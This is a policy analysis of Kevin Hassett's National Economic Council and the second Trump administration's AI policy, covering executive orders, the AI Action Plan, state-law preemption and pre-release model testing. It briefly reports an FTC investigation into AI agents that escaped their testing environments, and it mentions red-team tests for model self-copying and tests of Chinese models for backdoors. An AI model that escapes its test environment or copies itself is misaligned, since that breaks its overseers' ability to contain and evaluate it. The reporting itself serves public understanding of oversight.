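# Kevin Hassett, the National Economic Council and AI policy in the second Trump administration

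## Who makes AI policy in the White House, and where the National Economic Council fits

Kevin Hassett is an American economist who has directed the National Economic Council (NEC) since January 2025. The NEC is the White House office that coordinates economic policy across the federal government and organizes the economic advice that reaches the president. Hassett has spoken for the second Trump administration on AI's effects on the economy and on how the government should test new AI models. He may have less say over AI policy than this public role suggests, because the NEC has very little power of its own and shares responsibility for AI policy with a changing group of officials.

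President Bill Clinton created the National Economic Council (NEC) by executive order in January 1993. The order directs it to coordinate economic policymaking, coordinate advice to the president, check that decisions fit the president's goals, and monitor whether agencies carry them out. The council is formally a large committee that the president chairs and that includes most of the cabinet, but in Washington "the NEC" usually means the director and a small staff, who call the meetings and write the papers. Executive orders refer to the director as the Assistant to the President for Economic Policy. The post needs no Senate confirmation, and the NEC has no regulatory power. Clinton's order also kept the Treasury secretary as the government's senior economic official, so NEC directors have always worked alongside a more powerful colleague.

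### Executive orders and the interagency process

An executive order is a written presidential instruction to federal agencies. It binds those agencies, but only within powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president. Through an order, a president can have the Commerce Department use an authority it holds over AI companies, but cannot create a new authority or spend money that Congress has not approved. A later president can revoke the order with a signature, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order.

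Before the president signs an executive order, the draft normally goes through the interagency process. One or more White House offices write the text. The Office of Management and Budget circulates it to the affected departments for comments and objections, and the Justice Department checks that the order is lawful. Staff settle the disputes they can, and the rest go to deputies, then to cabinet members and finally to the president.

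An office like the NEC gains influence by drafting policy and running meetings. Whoever writes the draft chooses the starting point, and whoever runs the meeting has some say over who attends and which options the president sees. The departments also have leverage because they hold the legal authority and employ the people who would have to do the work. But a president can ignore this process, so there is a limit to what anyone can infer about an order's contents from who was supposed to write it.

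### Hassett's route to the job

Hassett worked as an economist at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in the 1990s and then spent two decades at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Outside economics he was best known for *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book with the journalist James Glassman that forecast that share prices would more than triple. In Trump's first term he chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, a separate White House body that does economic analysis and forecasting, while the NEC coordinates policy. Trump named him NEC director in November 2024, and he took office in January 2025. He was later a finalist for chair of the Federal Reserve, and his views on interest rates mattered more in that contest than anything he had said about AI. Trump chose Kevin Warsh, and Hassett was still at the NEC in late November 2026.

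### The council, the czar and the science office

Two other White House posts were more directly concerned with AI when the term began. Trump appointed the venture capitalist David Sacks to a new post, Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, which the press called "AI czar." The other post was director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, which Michael Kratsios has led since 2025.

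| Post | Legal basis | Senate confirmation | Main tools on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC director (Hassett) | Executive order of 1993 | No | Convenes departments, helps draft orders, advises on economic effects |
| AI czar (Sacks, to March 2026) | The president's choice | No | Advises the president, shapes orders and proposed laws |
| OSTP director (Kratsios) | Act of Congress of 1976 | Yes | Writes national strategies, sets research priorities with the budget office |

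None of these officials can order a company to do anything. Sacks was the one most closely associated with AI, but he had the least institutional support. When Trump announced Sacks's appointment in December 2024, Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, welcomed it but warned that AI and crypto together were a big portfolio and that Sacks would need a team. Sacks worked with people from the other two offices, mainly Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at OSTP, and later Ryan Baasch of the NEC.

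In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, an interview from spring 2026, Kratsios said that the United States has no science ministry, so OSTP tries to coordinate the work of many departments. Every year he and the budget director, Russell Vought, write a memo on research priorities, which agencies use in drawing up their budgets. OSTP does not control federal research spending, but the memo matters because that spending is about $200 billion a year. The office also writes national strategies that recommend actions to each agency, the best known being the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Kratsios left regulation to the agencies that already regulate a given use, such as the Food and Drug Administration for an AI medical diagnostic or the Federal Aviation Administration for a commercial drone.

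The same interview shows how a single AI question is divided among offices. The interviewer asked about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and its unreleased model Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Kratsios discussed which models soldiers may use on classified systems as a problem for the Pentagon, and said the national cyber director was running the protection of government and private computer networks. When she then asked whether AI layoffs would show up in the unemployment figures, Kratsios replied, "I'm not a labor economist," and expressed general optimism about the American workforce. That question falls naturally to the NEC, whose director advises on growth, prices and jobs. Hassett has no rival at OSTP on those subjects.

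### Departures and a new set of officials

The 2025 arrangement ended in the first half of 2026. Sacks gave up the czar post in March and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of mostly non-government members that writes reports and gives advice. Krishnan left mid-year. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described influence moving to a broader group, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and Baasch.

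Lutnick's rise shows that a department has powers a White House coordinator lacks. Commerce administers export controls, and that June Lutnick used them in a letter to Anthropic, which took down its two newest models. Neither the NEC nor OSTP could have sent that letter. Sources told Axios that Lutnick had once been out of favor for going off message in television interviews and for a weak grasp of the department's jurisdiction.

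Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had no formal role in overseeing AI testing, but Amazon took its worries about the safety of Anthropic's models to him. One of Axios's sources said companies and critical infrastructure operators trusted him. Wiles, who had rarely been involved in day-to-day AI policy, listened to Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial system and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and other officials thought Cairncross was not moving urgently enough.

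A dispute between the Treasury and another office over a threat to banks is close to what Clinton set up the NEC to resolve. Yet Hassett does not appear in the Axios account, while his deputy is one of its four central figures. The article relies largely on unnamed officials and covers the White House during a fight with one company, so it is limited evidence. It suggests that by mid-2026 the NEC took part in AI policy mostly through its technology staff, and that its director was more visible on the economy.

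### The NEC's technology desk

A deputy director is responsible for technology at the NEC. Robin Colwell held that post in 2025, and Ryan Baasch took over in January 2026. According to his Capitol Forum speaker biography, Baasch covers AI regulation, commercial space and telecommunications networks, and is also Deputy Assistant to the President on Economic Policy. He is a lawyer who clerked for Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson and spent five years at a large firm. He then held several posts in the Texas attorney general's office, where he supervised all the civil suits the office brought and argued appeals on free speech and technology.

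Axios reported that people in the administration saw Baasch as "carrying the torch" for Sacks and Krishnan. Baasch, who came to Washington from a state attorney general's office, had worked with both of them to influence AI legislation in Congress and to push for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state AI laws. Baasch's work on preemption kept the NEC involved in the most contested part of the administration's AI agenda after Sacks and Krishnan, who had led it, were gone.

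At an antitrust event in Washington on March 26, 2026, Baasch argued that the AI market was competitive and changing fast and that enforcers should be wary of stepping in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). "Concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now," he said. He counted at least five frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, and called it a blessing that one lab's model overtakes another's on some benchmark every week.

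This is reasonable evidence about the models themselves, because firms that keep losing the lead to one another are competing, whatever their size. It is much weaker evidence about the chips and cloud computing that all these labs have to buy, where there are fewer sellers and the lead changes less often. Even a market with five strong firms can be very hard for a sixth to enter when frontier models cost so much to train.

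The speech was not binding. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, and a deputy at the NEC can only tell them what the White House would like. By October, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. The investigation did not contradict Baasch on concentration, but it was much more scrutiny of the leading labs than the tone of his March remarks suggested.

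### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media. The name follows an executive order from the previous week that told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The group is led by Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence only that summer. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, calls him the administration's second AI czar. The vice chairs are Ferguson of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The group reports to Trump and Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

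Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Bessent also serve. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists Sacks as a member, but Riley, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he advises from outside government with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

The force has even less legal standing than the NEC. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority and no budget. Its members do bring powers of their own, including the FTC's power to investigate companies and the Pentagon's power to buy from them. Its charter calls for plans against AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", aims that could conflict.

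The force adopted that charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the members agreed to commission a risk report from the science advisers' council, which Sacks had gone to co-chair in March. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models themselves. Clayton and Cairncross took charge of a working group on the voluntary accord that six AI companies had signed in September. Michael was assigned to build a system for labs to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. According to a White House account reported by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

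The companies have since come to deal with the White House through the task force. On December 3, its chairs and company leaders agreed on the first deadlines under the accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House has also drawn the Commerce Department's model-testing unit closer. The unit's staff were answering informally to a White House office, according to a November Associated Press story, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

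None of these accounts lists Hassett, Kratsios or Baasch as a member of the force. The lists may be incomplete, and NEC staff could be helping with drafts without being members. But the senior economic official on the force is Bessent, and the officials running the work come mainly from intelligence, defense and law enforcement. Kratsios, still the president's science adviser, has a separate assignment to deliver to Congress, and he is connected to the force's work as the other co-chair of the council writing its risk report. Hassett still runs the NEC, and Baasch was the deputy there as of June, but neither has a publicly reported role in the force.

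## From Biden's revoked order to the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office and replaced it six months later, in July 2025, with the AI Action Plan. OSTP wrote the plan, and the NEC could comment on it. The NEC's staff became more involved when the administration then turned to state AI laws.

### What Biden's order required of developers

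In October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make AI companies report on their most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Under section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023), a company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or copy itself.

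Until Commerce set its own thresholds, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and computing power. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

The reporting rules in Biden's order did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model. Trump's officials objected to the regulation that might follow. The *2025 AI Action Plan* says the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime."

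### The revocation and the review

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, when he signed *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That order canceled 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda, and Executive Order 14110 was number 59 on the list. The revocation is often credited to Executive Order 14179, which came three days later, but in a March 2025 letter to the House speaker, Trump named the January 20 order as the one that had revoked Biden's.

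Trump is partly responsible for the confusion. His January 23 order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by stating that it revokes certain AI policies, but section 5 describes Executive Order 14110 as already "revoked." In December 2025, he explicitly credited the January 23 order with the revocation.

On January 23, Trump set a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." Revoking Biden's Executive Order 14110 had not canceled the rules and guidance that agencies issued under it, so Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. He gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and asked for an action plan within 180 days.

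On January 20, Trump told Hassett's NEC and the Domestic Policy Council to review everything agencies had done under the 78 canceled documents, including Biden's AI order. His January 23 order gave the AI part of that review to the science adviser, the AI czar and the national security adviser. It did not withdraw the first instruction, but in practice the NEC no longer shared the lead on AI.

### What "in coordination with" gave the NEC

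Trump assigned the action plan to the same three officials. Section 4 required them to work "in coordination with" the Assistant to the President for Economic Policy (Hassett), the domestic policy adviser and the budget director. Department heads would take part only if the science adviser and the national security adviser thought them relevant.

This wording guaranteed the NEC a place in the process, which no department had. The three leads had to involve Hassett's office but did not have to accept its comments. The office had no veto and no part of the plan to write. If the leads had left the NEC out, Hassett could only have complained to the chief of staff or the president, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The order also does not define "coordination." The NEC's influence depended on when it saw the text and who settled disagreements.

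### How OSTP wrote the plan

Dean Ball, a senior AI adviser at OSTP and the plan's main author, described the process soon after leaving government in a Statecraft interview, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. OSTP got the lead in the first days of the term. It "held the pen," in White House language, and Ball held it personally for most of the process. Whoever held the pen decided between agencies when they wanted incompatible changes. OSTP's position grew stronger in late May, when Marco Rubio reorganized the National Security Council and much of its AI work passed to OSTP by default.

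OSTP asked the public for ideas and received a little over 10,000 comments. Ball found that a small share were extremely useful, including detailed proposals on power for data centers. By late April he had a draft that was about 75% the same as the final plan. He spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree to it.

Ball avoided a single government-wide review because he thought it would be slow, make leaks more likely, and let officials comment on matters outside their field. Instead, an agency named in a recommendation saw everything under that recommendation's heading, but not the rest of the plan. Commerce was named so often that it saw nearly the whole plan. In effect, Ball ran 20 to 40 clearances at once, and he used AI to predict agencies' objections before meeting with them. Agencies saw the complete plan only at the last minute and had to approve only their own parts.

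White House offices, which would include the NEC, had better access to the text than most departments. They got all of it about a month before publication and could comment on any part. But most of the text had been in place since April, and Ball decided which comments to use. He did not discuss what the NEC asked for, so the NEC's effect on the plan is unknown.

### Why the plan says "should"

Ball called the plan a "should" document with no "shalls." In an executive order, "shall" is a command from the president to an agency. The plan is a report, and OSTP has no power to command agencies. Writing recommendations let Ball design his own clearance process. He ended up with more than 90 steps, all of which agencies could take with their existing legal powers and funding. But an agency can ignore a recommendation without disobeying the president.

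Trump signed three executive orders on July 23, 2025, the day the plan came out. The law firm Akin Gump summarized them in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). One directed agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy and ideological neutrality. Another sped up data center development. The third created the American AI Exports Program, which promotes exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. Ball said these orders did go through the usual interagency process.

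### What the plan recommends

The plan has three pillars: accelerating AI innovation, building AI infrastructure in the United States, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. Much of the first is deregulation, but it also includes research into how AI models work and how to control them. The third combines promoting American exports with stricter enforcement of controls on selling advanced chips to rivals.

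The plan's recommendation that mattered most later was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. These include help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI would work with the developers and with agencies that have relevant expertise. It would also test Chinese models for censorship and for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control or misuse a system). Biden's order had covered many of the same dangers, but it required developers to report their own test results. Under the plan, the government would do more of the testing itself, and companies would have no duty to take part.

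The AI Action Plan recommended shortening environmental review for data centers. It proposed new exemptions for projects that normally have little effect on the environment, and possibly a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act, so that builders would not need separate approval for each site. It also called for agencies with large landholdings to find sites for data centers and the power plants to supply them.

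The plan's section on workers is closest to the NEC's usual business. It would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau study AI's effects on jobs and wages, and it would create a research hub at the Labor Department to plan for different levels of disruption. The Treasury would clarify the tax treatment of AI training that employers pay for. None of the plan's recommendations, including those on workers, gives the NEC a task, partly because the NEC does not run programs. Hassett's office was therefore not responsible for carrying out any part of the plan.

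### Criticism, and what agencies carried out

The plan got a better reception than Ball had expected. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) especially welcomed the section on testing frontier models but added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

Ball's interviewer, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pressed him on the same weakness. OSTP had only 25 or 30 people when Ball left, against about 150 under Biden by Ball's estimate. The interviewer doubted that so few people could get the intelligence agencies, for example, to track Chinese AI labs as the plan recommends. Ball agreed that this was one of the hardest cases and that OSTP would need people who knew those agencies better than he did. He thought recommendations would succeed if senior officials kept caring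 about them and staff created deadlines, such as a scheduled visit by the president. This is a fair description of how the White House works, but it also means that a recommendation can fail simply because senior officials have moved on.

They also disagreed about federal land. Ball had deliberately given it less emphasis than Biden did, because he thought a lack of land was not what limited construction and that voters might resent giving up public land for distant billionaires. His critics at the Institute for Progress replied that federal sites had advantages besides the land itself, since a single authority could handle the permits and the government could demand better security in return. In September 2025 the Energy Department invited proposals for data centers at the Idaho National Laboratory and required each bidder to submit a security plan, much as the institute had wanted.

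The administration had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China, which the institute considered a significant risk. The plan recommends enforcing export controls more strictly, but doesn't specify which chips they should cover. Ball explained that the Commerce Department writes those rules. He thought there was a reasonable case for selling some chips to China, but only under a published framework, which the plan lacks, that set how good the chips could be and how many China could buy.

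Akin Gump reported that White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, or by July 2026 at the latest. Agencies acted on several parts of it in 2025. OSTP asked businesses which federal rules were holding back AI, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the budget office issued guidance on buying ideologically neutral models. These were among the easier steps, since publishing a report or a request for proposals takes much less time than building a data center.

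In June 2026, Trump signed an order seeking early access to American models, after which government testing of them went further than the plan had suggested. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order.

### The December order on state laws

The plan is fairly cautious about state AI laws. It recommends steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules while respecting their right to pass "prudent laws." Many Republicans wanted full preemption instead. The Senate had just rejected one version, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In November, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump backed them the next day, as Alvarez (2025) reported in *Moratoriums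 and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. That attempt also failed.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that fifty different sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that some states regulate companies beyond their borders, and that some laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models. The argument about start-ups is the most convincing, since a small company has fewer lawyers to track new rules. But it supports a single national standard, which Congress had not passed. Without one, blocking state laws would leave many uses of AI with no specific rules.

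An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states and told Commerce to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to the part of a federal broadband fund not needed for building networks. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways existing federal law might override state rules.

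Hassett appears in the December order twice, under his formal title, and has a smaller role than in either January order.

| Task | Who leads | NEC director's role |
|---|---|---|
| Review of actions under the 78 revoked documents (January 20, 2025) | NEC and Domestic Policy Council directors | Joint lead |
| Review of actions under Biden's AI order (January 23, 2025) | Science adviser, AI czar, national security adviser | None named |
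| AI Action Plan (January 23, 2025) | The same three officials | Leads must coordinate with him |
| Lawsuits against state AI laws (December 11, 2025) | Attorney general's task force | Task force consults him "from time to time" |
| List of onerous state laws (December 11, 2025) | Commerce secretary | Commerce consults him |
| Proposed law on preemption (December 11, 2025) | AI czar and science adviser | None named |

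Consulting the NEC could still matter, because choosing which state laws to challenge is a large part of the policy. An NEC economist could argue that one state's law costs companies too little to justify a lawsuit. But Trump left the NEC out of drafting the proposed federal law, the only step that could fully preempt state laws.

### The March framework and Congress

Kratsios and Sacks delivered that proposal on March 20, 2026. Their four-page National Policy Framework makes 27 recommendations in seven areas, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). It would leave oversight to existing agencies. Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," as Law360 reported in *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026), but states would keep their general laws on fraud, child safety and consumer protection, and their control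 over zoning. Which state AI laws survived would depend largely on how Congress and the courts defined an undue burden.

DHInsights credits the framework to Kratsios and Sacks alone. The NEC probably contributed through Baasch, its technology deputy, who worked with Sacks on AI legislation. There is no similar evidence that Hassett himself contributed.

Kratsios argued publicly for the framework that month, calling it common sense and potentially "very bipartisan." He pointed out that it paired preemption with popular measures, according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take'* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Ted Cruz supported it, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, said only that it "identifies key areas to address," according to Lawfare.

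By June there were at least two routes to a deal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a House bill that would override state laws for three years, but a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Meanwhile, the White House was offering to support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes in return for preemption of some state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn led those talks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The package, which included age verification, drew new opposition from free speech groups (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026).

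Six months after the December order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick path to a law.

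In early December 2026 there was still no federal standard. Democrats had made large gains in the November midterms. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the mixture of state laws to survive but thought the new Congress might pass a national standard and oversee AI more strictly. If Democrats help write that standard, it will probably override fewer state laws than Trump wanted.

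## Testing AI models before release: Hassett's drug-approval comparison and what followed

While Congress argued over state AI laws in the spring of 2026, the White House was working out how to respond to Claude Mythos, a new model that Anthropic announced in April. The model could quickly find and exploit weaknesses, some of them decades old, in widely used software, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access to a small group of technology companies and banks so that they could repair their systems before hackers had similar tools.

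Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos that month, as Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*. The White House also stopped Anthropic from offering the model to more companies, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Officials had no written policy for deciding who could use the model. The White House was less strict with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute.

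### Hassett's remark and the correction

On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI, its testing unit, early access to their models under a voluntary program, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Hassett went much further the next day, telling Fox Business that the White House was considering an executive order under which models that could create vulnerabilities would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug." He thought it "really quite likely" that the testing would extend to all AI companies, and said that building such a system was taking up almost all of his and his colleagues' time, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

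White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles responded on X that night that Trump and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers," according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Kahn calls this a rebuke to Hassett. But her sentence did not rule out compulsory testing, since a rule that applied to every company would not favor any of them. Wiles distanced the White House somewhat from Hassett but did not explain which part of his remark was wrong.

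Hassett gave his own correction on CNBC on May 11, saying that nobody at the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs," according to Bloomberg's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says*. He said Trump would decide whether to issue an order or whether the current system was good enough. Hassett still wanted officials and companies to test models before release to make sure they would not cause extreme harm. He indicated that Bessent, Wiles and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were coordinating the work, and did not include himself.

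### What drug approval would mean for AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States, and the company has to prove that the drug is safe and effective. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, clears its plans with the FDA before testing on people, and then usually runs three phases of human trials, the last with hundreds or thousands of patients. FDA scientists review the results, typically for six to ten months, and can reject the drug or ask for more evidence. Selling the drug before approval is illegal, so it stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive.

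Drug-style approval for AI would be much stricter than Biden's revoked order, which required companies to file reports but not to get permission. It would also be hard to run. A drug trial tests one product for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of different tasks, and there is no agreed set of tests that could prove it safe for all of them.

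CAISI, the obvious candidate to review the models, had a staff of about 30. It had received $30 million since 2024, less than similar centers in Canada and Singapore, according to figures from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute that Federal News Network reported.

### The draft that Trump withdrew

The draft order that leaked in May had little in common with drug approval. As Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) explain in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, most of it concerned the government's own computer networks. Under Section 3, which dealt with new models, a developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model." If it was, the developer could give officials up to 90 days' access before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the most sensitive government networks, would lead a classified process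 for deciding which models were covered. The drafters added a clause to rule out reading the section as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21, then canceled it about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

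Sacks, no longer the AI czar, had telephoned Trump that morning. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites *Washington Post* reporting that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build competing models, also spoke to the president. Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. But according to a Politico story that Kahn describes, he then told Trump that voluntary testing would work as a licensing system in practice and slow down new models, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. The accounts of these calls rely heavily on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know which mattered most, but Trump's public explanation is close to Sacks's argument about speed.

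### Security emergency or licensing system

Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency. They expected that if one company could build such a model, others soon would, and that early access would give the government and critical industries time to fix their software. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the voluntary system, but some of Trump's supporters wanted a stricter one. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to require testing and approval of powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% of Republican voters favored government testing before release.

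Sacks agreed that the threat was serious but thought it would come from elsewhere. He told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, so the government should focus on strengthening American systems. Much of the draft did that. His forecast is still a fair argument against a long review, because a 90-day wait would have used up half a six-month lead.

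Reviewing models before release also posed a practical problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each had required a 90-day review, the government could have been examining all six at once.

The fear of licensing is harder to assess. The draft ruled out licensing, but Trump or a later president could drop that clause. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a voluntary program can become the template for a compulsory one, but they thought the alternative was worse, because officials would keep getting access to models through private deals, with no stable rules. Ball, the action plan's main author, called that arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless."

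### The order of June 2

Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists only two notable changes from the May draft: the government would get 30 days' access instead of 90, and agencies also had to consult the Commerce secretary.

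| | FDA drug approval | May draft | June 2 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who must prove safety | The maker | Nobody | Nobody |
| Lead evaluator | FDA, a civilian regulator | NSA | NSA |
| Time | Usually 6 to 10 months of review | Up to 90 days' access | Up to 30 days' access |
| Power to block a release | Yes | None; licensing expressly excluded | None; licensing expressly excluded |

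Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying new models, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), published by the conservative site NewsBusters. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but "lost the war," since Trump had signed practically the same document. Cooksey is right that the text was practically the same. The change answered Sacks's objection about speed but did not address his fear that a later president would make the system compulsory.

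Under the order, the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) must design the system in consultation with Cairncross, the Commerce Department and Michael Kratsios of OSTP. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified threshold based only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would therefore not qualify. Sacks said officials had agreed to cover only large jumps in ability, such as Mythos, and not routine updates, but the order contains no such limit.

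The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners," outside organizations that get early access so they can protect their systems. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public may get access later.

The order assigns no tasks to Hassett or the NEC and does not give them the chance to comment that they had on the AI Action Plan. Bessent had the largest role of any economic official, and his department would also run a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate fixes for software flaws.

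Critics objected to giving the NSA so much of the work. Görgen points out that the FDA makes its rules after public comment, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court, while intelligence agencies work in secret. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. But the choice had a practical basis, since CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the classified information or knowledge of advanced hacking methods that the job required.

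Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but added that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled."

### Export controls and licensing in practice

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls let the department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad and, in many cases, to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

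The June 2 order neither authorized nor prevented this. Its ban on licensing covers only what officials do under section 3. Section 5 leaves the departments' other legal powers unchanged, including Commerce's power over exports, which comes from Congress.

A Lawfare analysis from October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government now licenses AI models in practice. This is convincing for the most capable models, because a company that needs officials' consent to keep its model available needs something very close to a license. But unlike a drug maker, it does not know in advance what evidence it must provide, or by when.

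The episode supports Ball's warning more than Sacks's. Sacks feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory, but that system did not yet exist in June. Officials used an older power and had no agreed procedure for applying it to a new model. Sacks could still reply that officials who see more models early will find more reasons to intervene.

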